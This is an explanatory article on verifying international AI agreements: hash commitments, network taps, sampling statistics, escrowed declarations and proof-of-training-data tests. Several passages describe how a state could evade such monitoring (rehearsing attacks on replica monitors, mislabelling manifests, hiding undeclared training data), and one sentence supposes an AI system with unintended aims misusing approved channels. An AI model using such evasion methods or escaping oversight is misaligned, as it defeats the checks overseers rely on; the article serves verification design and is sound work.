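# How verifiers detect withheld data and provers protect their secrets in AI agreements

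## Why each side has to check the other

In an international agreement on artificial intelligence, states make promises about which AI models they will train, which they will run, and for what purposes. Verification is how each state checks whether the others keep those promises. For missiles and warships, states could do much of this from outside, by satellite or by spying. These methods reveal much less about computing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that such methods can show roughly how large a rival's computing and power supply are but cannot give reliable, continuing detail about what the machines compute. To get that detail, a state needs the cooperation of the other side, which also keeps secrets on those machines.

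Suppose that two rival states, A and B, agree to run only registered models. A model gets onto a shared register by passing agreed safety tests, and neither state may run any other model, even internally. State A has a site with 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The site answers about 17 billion requests a day, or about one per second for each accelerator. The accelerator and request counts come from the reference fleet in Cankaya (2026), *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft of a design for checking AI computing between hostile powers. The request count assumes a fairly small model; a model a hundred times larger would cut it about a hundredfold. State B wants to know whether every answer came from a registered model, and whether part of the site is secretly training an unregistered one.

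At this site, State A is the Prover, which has to show that it follows the rules, and State B is the Verifier, which checks. At B's own data centres, the roles are reversed. Cankaya assumes the worst case for both: the Prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules undetected, and the Verifier is a similar alliance trying to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data. Because each state plays both roles, it has some reason to limit its demands in the bargaining, since any more intrusive check it demands abroad would also apply at home.

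No agreement with checks of this kind exists, and the public record shows no negotiations towards one. The United States and China have so far agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). They have also agreed on the principle that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither side has explained how it will work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

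The research is somewhat further along than the diplomacy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanisms that vary in maturity and still need research, testing and the involvement of governments and industry.

### Openness costs security

State B could answer its question by reading everything on A's site. But it would then also have A's models, code and the private requests of A's customers, who may include A's army. Political scientists call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove a state's compliance also exposes that state to harm.

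Iraq in the 1990s is the standard cautionary example. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors from the UN Special Commission, which the Security Council had set up to oversee Iraq's disarmament. Harack and colleagues, citing a 2018 article by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to his fear that inspections would reveal how the regime's security apparatus worked, which foreign powers could then use to attack the regime. Inspectors who are refused access cannot tell whether a site hides a violation or an unrelated secret. If State A closed a server hall to State B because A's intelligence service was using a properly registered model there, B could not tell whether A was hiding a violation.

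The tradeoff gets worse the more sensitive the information is, and the more irrelevant information comes along with the relevant part. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and Harack and colleagues say one main reason is that effective checks would have meant collecting information on civilian biotechnology, including trade secrets. The tradeoff also depends on what the Verifier already knows. If B's spies had already copied everything an inspection could reveal, A would lose nothing by letting the inspectors in.

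In the running case, B needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether this site ran only registered models, but the records that would justify the answer contain almost everything A wants to hide. Ideally, B would learn the answer and nothing else. Harack and colleagues know of no existing system that achieves this, though they think it can be approximated with existing hardware, including confidential computing (hardware that hides data even from the machine's operator).

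### A true declaration can still leave things out

State A can easily show that it has a registered model by running the model while B watches. Showing that it has no unregistered model is much harder, because there is no object to point to. Harack and colleagues describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. A Prover can make its declared facilities, people and processes fully open to inspection, and the Verifier may still wonder whether the Prover has others that it did not declare.

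Suppose A has 200,000 accelerators but declares only 190,000 of them, listing the registered model that each one ran during the month. B checks every entry and finds them all true, but the other 10,000 accelerators may have spent the month training something forbidden. Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) distinguish *correctness*, which means that what a declaration contains is true, from *completeness*, which means that it leaves out nothing relevant. A's declaration is correct but incomplete, and B can't discover the omission by checking the entries.

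Verifiers have some ways to cope. They still start from declarations, because a declaration makes a limited number of concrete claims, and one contradiction is enough to show that it is false. They also search separately for omissions, and they make use of the fact that some inputs are finite. If B knows that the site holds 200,000 accelerators and can account for 95 percent of their working time, A can be hiding at most the work of 10,000 accelerators there. If B can account for 99 percent, the maximum drops to 2,000. That is still a lot of computing, but B now has an upper limit on what it is missing. The arithmetic only holds for chips that B knows about. Harack and colleagues concede that secret chip production would make such an account misleading, but they add that a country that puts a lot of money and skilled people into its known production has less left over for secret production.

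### Hashes and commitments

State A's records are too sensitive to give to State B, but B can't simply let A keep them, because A could edit them before an inspection. A fairly old cryptographic technique addresses this problem.

A hash function turns any file into a fingerprint of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, and comparing the two hashes doesn't reveal that the words are nearly the same. Computing a file's hash is quick, but nobody has published a practical way to work back from a hash to an unknown file, or to find a second file with the same hash. Someone who suspects that the file contains just one common English word can still guess it by hashing the whole dictionary and looking for a match. People usually prevent this by adding a long random string to the file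 before hashing it.

A commitment is a hash that binds A to a record. Suppose A's site answers a request on Monday, and B receives a hash of the record, which covers the model, the request and the answer. B learns nothing about the contents from the hash. On Friday, B issues a challenge, which is a demand for the data behind that hash. A has to produce the record in a protected place where B's people cannot copy it. A machine then hashes the record again, and the result has to match Monday's hash. If A has changed even one character, the hashes won't match.

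A commitment only fixes the data. A could have written a false record on Monday and committed to that, or served a second request and committed to nothing. Harack and colleagues warn that unless commitments are opened, ideally at random or at the rival's choosing, they could conceal a lie that surfaces only much later. It therefore matters who makes the hashes and from what data. In Cankaya's design, network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable, make the hashes, so A can't choose which traffic is hashed.

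### Cheating that does not pay

Even so, no set of instruments will make it impossible for a capable state to cheat using 200,000 of its own chips. US Secretary of State George Shultz, quoted by Harack and colleagues, testified in 1988 about the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." The treaty's defenders asked only that the checks be good enough.

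A way to say what "good enough" means comes from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, whose 2007 paper "Security Against Covert Adversaries" deals with a party that will cheat if it can get away with it, and only then. Cankaya draws a simple rule from their model. The prospect of exposure deters cheating when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C the cost of exposure to the cheat, and G the expected gain. Say that a secret model would be worth 10 to State A, in whatever units a government uses for such things, and that exposure would cost it 100, because B would tear up the agreement and start racing. Any chance of detection above 10 percent is then enough. If the secret model is worth 60, B needs better than 60 percent.

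A covert attacker has to stay hidden every time, whereas one who does not mind exposure can try again after every failure, so the Verifier can combine several imperfect checks against a covert attacker. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat with a 20 percent chance of slipping past one check and a 5 percent chance of slipping past another has a 1 percent chance of slipping past both. The risk of exposure also grows with time. If each day of a hidden training run carries a 2 percent risk, a hundred days carry about 87 percent.

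Both of these calculations assume independence, which is their weakest point. Two checks that share a flaw may fail together. Cankaya also points out that a state can build a replica of the monitoring system, rehearse attacks on it in secret, and use only those that have proved reliable. A trick that works on the first day will then probably work on the hundredth, so the 87 percent figure no longer holds. Cankaya still considers this difficult, because the trick has to get through all the layers at once, at every attempt.

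The rule fails more completely against a party that is ready to leave the agreement. If State A plans to withdraw next spring and is caught this winter, it loses only a few months of a treaty it no longer wants, so C is very small and even near-certain detection won't deter it. Detection also fails to deter when G is very large, for example because A's leaders believe that one secret model would give them a lasting military lead. Harack and colleagues accept that any scheme has to account for states leaving, including the possibility that a host state seizes the verification equipment on its soil.

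Checks also have to produce results quickly enough for the other side to act. In nuclear planning, break-out time is roughly how long a state would need to produce a weapon, and it affects how often inspectors have to look. If A could finish a dangerous model in six weeks, a check that reports after six months would be too late for B to stop it. Cankaya makes the related point that deterrence needs timely penalties. False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a cheat who can plausibly blame a glitch has less to fear from exposure.

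One reader of Cankaya's draft raised the possibility that an AI system with aims its owners did not intend could misuse approved channels while both governments complied in good faith. Deterrence depends on the adversary having a stake in what happens after it is caught, and such a system may have none.

### The two claims

Harack and colleagues propose running the sensitive checks in a closed computing facility on neutral ground, which both states inspect and monitor. The state being checked, the Prover, sends in encrypted data that only the machines inside can read. The other state, the Verifier, runs its tests on the data there, and only the agreed results leave. They assert that if the Prover tries to hide or exclude data, the Verifier "has many tools for noticing". If the Verifier tries to use its evaluations to take secrets out without permission, they say the Prover "can defect such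 efforts".

"Defect" is evidently a typo for "detect" or "deflect", and the difference matters. A Prover that deflects an attempted theft keeps its secret, but one that detects it may do so only after the secret has been stolen. Exposing a Verifier that stole model weights does not undo the theft. Deterrence applies to a Verifier that steals as much as to a Prover that cheats, but the Prover has more reason than the Verifier to want prevention.

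Both claims have little support where they appear. A footnote to the claim about theft explains that both sides inspect the code before it runs, that further evaluations can examine any parts that stay hidden, and that a facility with no outside connection is even harder to steal from. The claim about omissions has no footnote, although other chapters describe tools that might detect them.

The scope of that claim is also ambiguous. *Declared* computing is the machines and the work that State A has put on its list. *Undeclared* computing can mean a hidden job on a listed machine or a whole data centre that B doesn't know about. Another reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the design cannot withstand a government and its companies colluding to build such a data centre, and that it needs trustworthy tracking of chips at the very least. Cankaya agreed and called the problem very important,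 but left it out of scope as a matter more for politics than for technology. B's instruments already monitor the chips, memory and cables that a hidden job on a listed machine would use. B has no instruments at a hidden site, so it has to look for signs of the site in chip sales, electricity supply and the people who work there.

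## Recording what was done and checking random samples

State B needs a record of the work at a site that State A has declared. A must not be able to edit this record afterwards, and B must be able to test it without reading all of it. Cankaya's draft design, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, handles recording and testing separately. Simple devices on the site's cables hash all the traffic around the clock, without evaluating it. B later picks a few of the hashes, and A has to produce the data they were computed from. A reveals very little this way, but it never knows in advance which records it will have to produce.

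### From a request to a hash

A network tap makes the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) places it where all traffic between the data centre and the outside world has to pass. In the paper's main layout, the tap sits just inside the gateway that removes the internet encryption, so it handles readable data. If A also encrypts its internal traffic, the tap hashes the encrypted version, and A has to keep the keys for a later audit.

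Suppose a customer of A sends a request and gets back an answer of 70 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. In a simplified case from Cankaya and colleagues, each token leaves in its own network packet, and the tap computes one hash over every 150 packets. The tap cannot detect where an answer begins or ends. If the first hash starts with another customer's answer of 120 tokens, it covers those 120 packets and the first 30 of the new answer. The next hash covers the remaining 40 and whatever follows, which may be a file transfer or an administrator's session.

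Cankaya's draft calls for the tap to use fixed circuits and no software, because a device that interpreted files and requests would be harder to inspect and easier to attack.

The hashes travel to B over an optical fibre. A splitter, which is little more than two fused glass fibres, gives A a copy of whatever the tap sends. A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that B's device sends nothing else. Both sides store the hashes and record the arrival times themselves, because a timestamp made by the tap could carry hidden information.

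The two states have to agree how many packets go into one hash. One packet per hash would leave an audit very little to recompute but produce an enormous number of hashes. Grouping more packets reduces storage but makes an audit recompute more, up to a month of work if one hash covers a whole month. Hashing too little data at a time also lets B guess what A hashed. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, B could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up A's answers one by one. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single chip as fast as Bitcoin-mining hardware could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ inputs a month, enough to find any meaningful text of fewer than about seven tokens. Putting 100 or more packets in each hash prevents this kind of guessing.

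A also has to store the plaintext. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators running at full capacity, with about 200 bytes of packaging around every token, would produce 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives at early-2026 prices. A's site is twice as large, so its drives would cost about €45 million. Cankaya and colleagues put the storage cost at under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre, and expect that compression and less wasteful packaging could cut the volume by orders of magnitude. Their estimate leaves out spare copies, though, and covers only the answers that the models send. Cankaya's draft lists the actual mix of traffic at the edge of an AI data centre as an open question.

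Nobody has built the whole device yet. A software simulation of it ran at about 39 megabits per second, while 100,000 busy accelerators would send out about 320,000 megabits per second. Special-purpose hardware is much faster than a simulation, and most of the parts are already on the market. The German stock exchange in Frankfurt, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its trading traffic. But a state with its own chip engineers is a stronger opponent than traders who disguise their orders.

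### Manifests and challenges

Hashes alone don't show which traffic was requests and which was a software update. A therefore writes a manifest, its own list of what each stretch of hashed traffic is. For example, the manifest records that Monday's first hash covers all of one answer and tokens 1 to 30 of another. In Cankaya's design, A can write two versions. The private one stays at the site and holds the requests, the answers and the technical details needed to repeat the computation. The public one, which A may choose to give to B, has only coarse labels, such as "answer to a request" for one range of hashes and "file download" for the next.

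On Friday, B challenges Monday's first hash. The challenge enters a sealed evaluation environment at A's site over a one-way link, and A supplies the contents of the 150 packets and the private manifest entries. Each side has its own computers inside. The computers hash the data again, compare the result with Monday's hash, reassemble the two answers and check them against the manifest. They then rerun the model to see whether it gives the same answers, and check that it is on the register. If both sides' computers agree that every check has passed, the only thing that leaves the environment may be the hash, marked as passed. Because the tap does not separate one answer from the next, the audit also covers a second customer whom nobody meant to check.

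If A cannot produce the data, or if the data do not give Monday's hash, A fails the challenge. Under a less strict rule, A could discard incriminating records without failing. An honest Prover with a broken disk also fails, so A has good reason to pay for spare copies. A rerun that gives a different answer is more ambiguous. The technical details may have been false, the equipment may have malfunctioned, or the work may not have been what A claimed, so Cankaya's draft calls for an investigation. It also calls for one if the two sides' computers disagree, in which case no result leaves the room.

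B can also recheck old records with better software. If A cheated, it would have to evade both current checks and any later ones made while the agreement still requires A to keep the plaintext. Each extra year of storage costs about as much as the one before, so the states would have to negotiate how long A must keep it.

### Deleted entries and entries that nobody made

A cannot delete hashes from B's copy, but A could drop one before it reaches B, because the hashes pass through A's equipment on their way out. A hash chain exposes this because each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If A drops the third entry, the fourth contains a hash that matches nothing B has received. To hide the gap, A would have to rewrite the fourth entry and every one after it.

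For billions of records, a hash tree (or Merkle tree) is more practical. A computer hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the resulting hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Changing or removing any record changes the root. To prove that a record belongs to the tree, A hands over the record and one neighbouring hash from each level. For a day's 17 billion requests at A's site, that comes to 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. Cankaya's draft suggests that the taps sign the roots of such a tree as it grows, so that B would notice if A dropped anything between the tap and the border.

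Chains and trees only protect records that exist, a limit that Dogru (2026) points out for hash chains in *Disclosure Evidence*, a working draft written for the internet's standards process. Detecting that a record was never created takes a second account of the same activity from a different source. In Dogru's setting, an AI assistant reads a company's database through a gateway that writes a signed receipt for every access, and the database keeps its own activity counters. If someone bypasses the gateway, the counters rise without a matching receipt.

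The comparison starts with counter readings from the beginning and end of a period. If any counter has gone down, someone has reset or altered it, and the whole period is invalid. For each kind of activity that has gone up, the checker works out which data it touched and looks for a receipt that names that data. Each item is then classed as matched, activity without a receipt, a receipt without activity, excluded by a rule fixed beforehand, or undecided. Dogru forbids counting undecided items as matched or including them in a percentage.

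At A's site, the manifest would serve as the receipts, and the counters might record how often the servers load each model file. If one file's counter rose by 12 overnight and the manifest never mentions that file, B can ask A to explain the loads. But if the manifest mentions the file even once, the method cannot distinguish 12 loads from 12,000. It checks only whether an active file has a receipt, not how many, because one request can legitimately trigger several operations. A limit on operations per request would help, but in Dogru's scheme the operator declares both that limit and the exclusions, and can set them generously to hide activity. An operator who controls the counters can also suppress them, so between rival states the counters would have to sit somewhere that A cannot write to. The scheme has had little use so far. One partial implementation has been running at one site since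 July 2026, and it does not yet include the declared limits.

A similar comparison could work between data centres. A reader of Cankaya's draft suggested that if A trains a model across two monitored sites, every hash of traffic leaving one should match a hash of traffic entering the other. An unmatched hash would mean that data had gone somewhere else. Cankaya thought capturing all of that traffic would be expensive and proposed sampling the links at random.

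### Revealing a declaration step by step

All of this applies to sites that A has declared, but A may hesitate to declare them because a full list of its data centres could also serve as a list of targets. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019), proposed a way around the same problem for North Korea's nuclear programme. The United States wanted a complete declaration at the start of talks, and North Korea did not want to hand over a list of targets that the United States could still use if the talks collapsed.

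Their escrow is a hash tree with one leaf for each point on a map grid. The points are one arcminute apart, or roughly a mile, which gives 151,200 across North Korea. The country was expected to declare only 100 to 200 sites, so nearly all the leaves commit to an empty location. North Korea would publish the root, a number short enough to write on a piece of paper, and open individual leaves as the talks progressed. Opening a leaf takes 18 neighbouring hashes and reveals nothing about any other location. Each leaf also has layers, so North Korea can reveal the type of site early and the number of warheads only just before an inspection. Each commitment includes a random number from North Korea, which prevents others from guessing the contents, and another from an outside source, which proves that the declaration is no older than that number.

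The empty leaves help a verifier check that a declaration is complete. Suppose State A has committed to its data centres in this way, and State B's satellites spot a large building with its own power line. B names the grid point, and A has to open the leaf. If the leaf describes a data centre, A had already declared the site and the inspection can wait. If the leaf is empty, A has to let inspectors in to show that the building is harmless. A cannot add the site after B asks, because that would change the root.

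A can still leave out a site and hope that B never asks about it. B has to find hidden sites by other means, but for each one it finds, it can use the escrow to prove that A's declaration was false.

Who chooses the order of inspections also matters. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence if inspectors could pick sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known. B would learn very little about an eleventh site from ten clean inspections at sites A chose. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, addresses this by using public random numbers to select which missile silos a state must show to be empty. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply commitments to individual warheads and add mathematical proofs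 that a state is within its limits, without revealing the underlying data.

### How many checks are enough

Random choice also makes it possible to calculate what a clean result is worth. Let p be the share of records that break the rules, and n the number of records that B checks. One randomly chosen record is innocent with probability 1 − p. All n are innocent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and in that case B finds nothing. So

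chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of A's records are violations and B checks 300, the chance that B finds no violations is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9 percent, so B has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If all 300 checks are clean, B can rule out a violating share above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. For small shares, n clean checks rule out anything above roughly 3/n at the same confidence. The table applies the formula to A's site, counting each of its 17 billion daily requests as one record.

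| Clean checks in a day | Violating share ruled out (95% confidence) | The same share in requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | about 500 million |
| 300 | above 0.99% | about 170 million |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | about 51 million |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | about 17 million |
| 10,000 | above 0.03% | about 5 million |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, because each draw has the same chance p of hitting a violation whether there are 10,000 records or 17 billion. The formula assumes that B might draw the same record twice. If B never repeats a record, a small site is slightly easier to check. With 10,000 records, B's chance of missing a 1 percent violation in 300 draws falls from 4.9 to 4.7 percent. At A's site, 3,000 checks a day cover only one request in 5.7 million. Sampling so few requests is practical even if each check is slow and takes a lot of computation,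 as it would with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its data.

But as the last column of the table shows, A could still be answering some 17 million forbidden requests a day after 3,000 clean checks. The number of checks B needs stays constant as the fleet grows only if B wants to limit the share of work that is forbidden. To limit the absolute amount, B needs more checks for a larger fleet. A hidden job that produces 1 percent of the records at a site of 200,000 accelerators takes about 300 checks to find. At a site of two million accelerators, the same job produces only 0.1 percent of the records and takes about 3,000 checks to find. To rule out more than 1,000 forbidden requests a day at A's site, B would need about 51 million checks a day.

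The longer B keeps checking, the more likely it is to detect a steady violation. If 0.01 percent of requests are forbidden and B checks 3,000 requests a day, it has a 26 percent chance of finding a forbidden one on the first day and a 95 percent chance within ten days.

### What a random sample misses

Some violations need to happen only once to do harm. Suppose a single answer at A's site contains a working weapon design. B's 3,000 checks have a one in 5.7 million chance of including it, and waiting doesn't improve that chance because the answer never recurs.

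The theft or removal of a secretly trained model is a less extreme case. A one-terabyte model file is about 0.014 percent of the data that A's site would send out on a busy day, based on Cankaya and colleagues' traffic estimate. If every hash covers the same amount of data, 3,000 checks on that day have about a 35 percent chance of including part of the file. The training run that produced it might have used 10,000 accelerators, 5 percent of the site's total, for weeks. Sampling traffic doesn't measure how much computing was done, and a training run does a great deal of computing for every byte it sends out.

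The sample also leaves out anything that never crossed a tap. Cankaya and colleagues write that taps at the edge of a site do not directly prevent hidden work, but make it hard to get the results out. A result could still leave by radio, over the power lines or in someone's pocket, and their design assumes that guards and sensors have closed those routes. If A's people use a hidden model inside the monitored perimeter, its answers may never pass a tap at the edge. Taps on the internal links would help, but they are harder and more expensive to run because those links carry far more data.

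Sampling also depends on what counts as one record. One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that the design seems to let the Prover control how work maps onto hashes, and suspected that this could be exploited, without working out how. If A could pack a month of forbidden work into one very long record, p in the formula would shrink to almost nothing while the amount of forbidden work stayed the same. A loses this choice if both sides agree beforehand on a fixed quantity of data per hash, which the tap applies mechanically. A could still write a misleading manifest, so the evaluation has to test the manifest against the data every time.

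Finally, the formula assumes that a check detects every violation it lands on. If it detects only half of them, p is effectively halved and B needs twice as many checks. If A has found a disguise that always works, B won't detect the violations however many checks it makes.

### Uniform and targeted challenges

B could use the labels in the public manifest to decide what to check. For example, it could challenge every large outgoing file and ignore most of the customer traffic. It would then almost certainly inspect the one-terabyte model if A had labelled it as a file. But if A were cheating, it would label the model as something else, such as millions of ordinary answers. Uniform sampling makes that risky, because every random check also tests whether the label is true.

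A sensible Verifier would therefore use both random and targeted checks. If B uses 1,000 of its 3,000 daily checks on suspicious-looking transfers, the other 2,000 random checks still rule out a violating share above 0.15 percent. B gives up a little statistical certainty but is much more likely to catch violations that are rare but leave a recognisable trace. The targeted checks do not count towards the formula, because B cannot infer anything about the rest from a clean result for file transfers. They also have a diplomatic drawback, since each one shows A what B suspects.

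For the uniform part, A must not be able to predict the draw, and the draw must happen after the hashes are fixed. Otherwise A could prepare clean records for the places where B will look. But if B alone makes the draw, A can't tell whether it was random. Cankaya and colleagues describe a coin-flip protocol that would solve this, though they describe it for a different part of their device. Each side commits to a random number, both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them into one that neither side could have controlled.

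### If the hash function fails

All these procedures depend on the hash function. B needs it to be infeasible to find two records with the same hash, because otherwise A could send a forbidden record past the tap on Monday and produce an innocent one with the same hash on Friday. Since B will hold the hashes for years, A needs it to be infeasible to work back from a hash to the record.

With a sound 256-bit hash, finding two different records with the same hash by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take a million Bitcoin-mining chips some 54 billion years. The realistic danger is a mathematical shortcut. Researchers have found shortcuts for older functions such as SHA-1 and eventually produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash, although cryptographers had expected this for years.

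AI has made surprises of this sort more likely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Neither is a hash function, and no system in use was affected. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. According to the statement, researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. It names no algorithm and does not mention hash functions. It describes the weaknesses as posing no immediate threat to the public and not affecting the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

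So there is no reason to conclude that hashes are affected. If anything, the statement suggests they aren't, because one of the NIST standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely out of hash functions. But the companies are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't check how extensive the weaknesses are.

The US National Security Agency responded by urging a faster move to the post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. Switching is harder for a treaty than for a website, because the taps are fixed circuits and the old hashes have to remain valid as evidence. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions from the start, so that each state can propose one it trusts and the combination is secure as long as either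 of them is. If doubts arise later, A can commit to its stored records again under a new function. A has to do this while the old function is still sound, and B has to check the records against the old hashes at the same time. Otherwise, A could alter its records during the changeover.

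## Finding training data that was left out of the declaration

Traffic records reveal little about what data a model was trained on. Suppose the agreement forbids training on laboratory instructions for making pathogens more dangerous. State A registers a new model and declares 10 trillion tokens of training data, none of which breaks the rule. State B can confirm this by examining the data in a protected room. But B can't tell from that data whether A also trained the model on something else, and the finished model is a file of numbers with no list of its sources.

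B's best-studied option is to demand a record of the whole training run and test whether the declared data produce the declared model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) named this problem Proof-of-Training-Data in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their experiments are three years old and used small models, but later proposals still build on their method.

### The training transcript

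A language model starts with random weights. The training program feeds it a batch of text, measures how badly it predicts that text, adjusts the weights slightly and moves on to the next batch. Developers routinely save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint.

A's training transcript consists of the data in the order it was used, the code and settings (including the random seeds), and all the checkpoints. A segment is the training between two consecutive checkpoints. B could rerun the entire transcript and compare the result with A's model, but this would take as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues point out that a government doing this for every AI developer would need as much computing as all of them combined.

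Proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who had trained a model, involved rerunning only a few segments of the training. Others soon found ways to forge the transcripts. It also assumed that a forger would use less computing than the original training took, since otherwise the forger might as well train a model honestly. But a state hiding a forbidden dataset might be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore wanted a protocol that would withstand any computationally feasible forgery. They concede that they did not achieve this, and describe their tests as heuristics and an opening proposal.

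B has to rule out two kinds of forgery. A might invent checkpoints that the declared data would never produce. Or A might look for a second, innocuous dataset that leads to the same final model. Rerunning the segments would then match the declaration even though it was false.

### Fixing the starting weights and the order of the data

The protocol blocks the second kind of forgery by taking away A's freedom to choose the random parts of training. A has to compute its seed s from the data:

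s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the documents, ∘ joins strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that A picks so it can rerun an experiment with different random choices. Public random-number generators then turn s into the starting weights and the order of the documents. B can repeat the calculation using only the hashes.

If A changes a single character in one document, the seed changes, and so do the starting weights and the order of the documents. Known forgeries depend on controlling these. In one, the forger starts training from weights that are already close to the finished model. In another, the forger designs or arranges documents so that each batch pushes the weights towards a chosen target, which no longer works if the forger can't predict when each document will come up. The same check exposes A if it secretly started the run from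 a model it had already trained on forbidden data. Harack and colleagues suggest that the agreement require anyone who declares a new model to name a verifiable source of randomness for its starting weights.

The seed does not expose extra data, though, because A can compute the seed from the declared documents, follow the declared order, and insert undeclared documents between the declared ones.

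### Traces of recent training

Choi and colleagues use a side effect of training to detect invented checkpoints with little computation. Just after training on a document, a model predicts that document slightly better than comparable text it was not trained on. This advantage fades as training continues.

The measure of bad prediction is the loss, and lower is better. For a document d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

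M(d, W) = average loss on held-back documents − loss on d

The held-back documents come from the same dataset, but A must leave them out of training, and the seed determines which ones they are. The useful quantity is the change in M over a segment:

ΔM = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the average loss on held-back documents is 3.00 at both checkpoints, and the loss on one declared document falls from 3.10 to 2.85. M rises from −0.10 to 0.15, so ΔM is 0.25. One document isn't enough evidence, so B takes 20 from the list for this segment and compares each one's ΔM with the median across the whole training set. If A's declared order were false, each document would have an even chance of being above the median, and 16 or more of the 20 would be above it only about 0.6 percent of the time. If B finds 16 above it, B can be fairly confident that A used data from this list at this point in the run.

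A second statistic estimates how much of the list A may have skipped. B finds the ΔM value below which the lowest tenth of the held-back documents fall, and counts how many declared documents fall below it too:

λ = share of declared documents below the line ÷ share of held-back documents below the line

Suppose 10 of 1,000 declared documents, or 1 percent, are below the line, compared with 10 percent of the held-back ones. Then λ is 0.1, and A skipped at most about a tenth of the list. If A had skipped half the list, about 50 of the 500 skipped documents would be below the line, the same rate as for held-back ones, along with about 5 of the other 500, and λ would be 0.55. A high λ doesn't prove that A cheated, because λ is only an upper limit, but B can use it to choose which segment to rerun.

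These tests need only a small sample of documents from each segment. With a 1 percent sample, B uses about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training, plus whatever is needed to rerun segments.

### Undeclared data and unused data

A can misstate its data in two ways. *Data subtraction* means declaring documents that A did not use, for example to claim safety training that never took place. Memorisation tests are good at detecting this. *Data addition* means training on documents that A did not declare, which is the omission B is worried about here. Memorisation tests can't detect it, because B doesn't have the missing documents and so can't measure the model's loss on them.

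| What A does | Name in the 2023 paper | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on data it did not declare | Data addition | An unusually large change in the weights, then rerunning the segment |
| Declares data it did not train on | Data subtraction | A high λ, then rerunning the segment |
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Gluing | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the data before the join |
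| Invents checkpoints between two real ones | Interpolation | No trace of the data declared for those checkpoints |

Gluing can also hide undeclared data, since the second run may have used anything at all before the join.

To detect added data, B has to rerun part of the training. It starts from A's checkpoint at the beginning of a segment, trains on the declared data with the declared code, and compares its result with A's next checkpoint. The error is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved about 50 units and the two results are 1 unit apart, the error is 2 percent. Honest reruns also differ slightly because of rounding in the hardware, so B first needs to know how large that difference usually is. If honest reruns give an error of 2 percent, an error of 20 percent would be strong evidence that A's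 segment contained something undeclared.

Choi and colleagues tried this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved 18 checkpoints, so each segment covered about 490 million tokens. In separate trials they added undeclared data to the first, tenth or last segment. They added either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data in the form of GitHub code, which came to roughly 25 million tokens, or 0.3 percent of the whole run. The memorisation test found no difference, but the weights moved noticeably far in the altered segments, and rerunning those segments distinguished them from segments trained only on declared data. The team repeated the test on the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, adding one thirty-second more data to a single segment. Rerunning again exposed the addition, but they report a visible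 jump in the weights only for the segment in the middle of the run.

To test data subtraction, the researchers skipped 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment and computed λ from 1 percent of the data. Over 20 repetitions with different seeds, λ consistently separated the honest segments from the altered ones, even when only 5 percent was skipped. The method also worked on Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but it gave a poor limit for the 70-million-parameter model. It is encouraging that larger models show the effect more clearly, since a treaty would cover models far larger than any of these.

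The results are plots of how far apart honest and altered runs are, over 4 to 20 repetitions. They don't give detection or false alarm rates, so B can't get from them the probability of detection p that it needs to decide whether cheating would be worthwhile.

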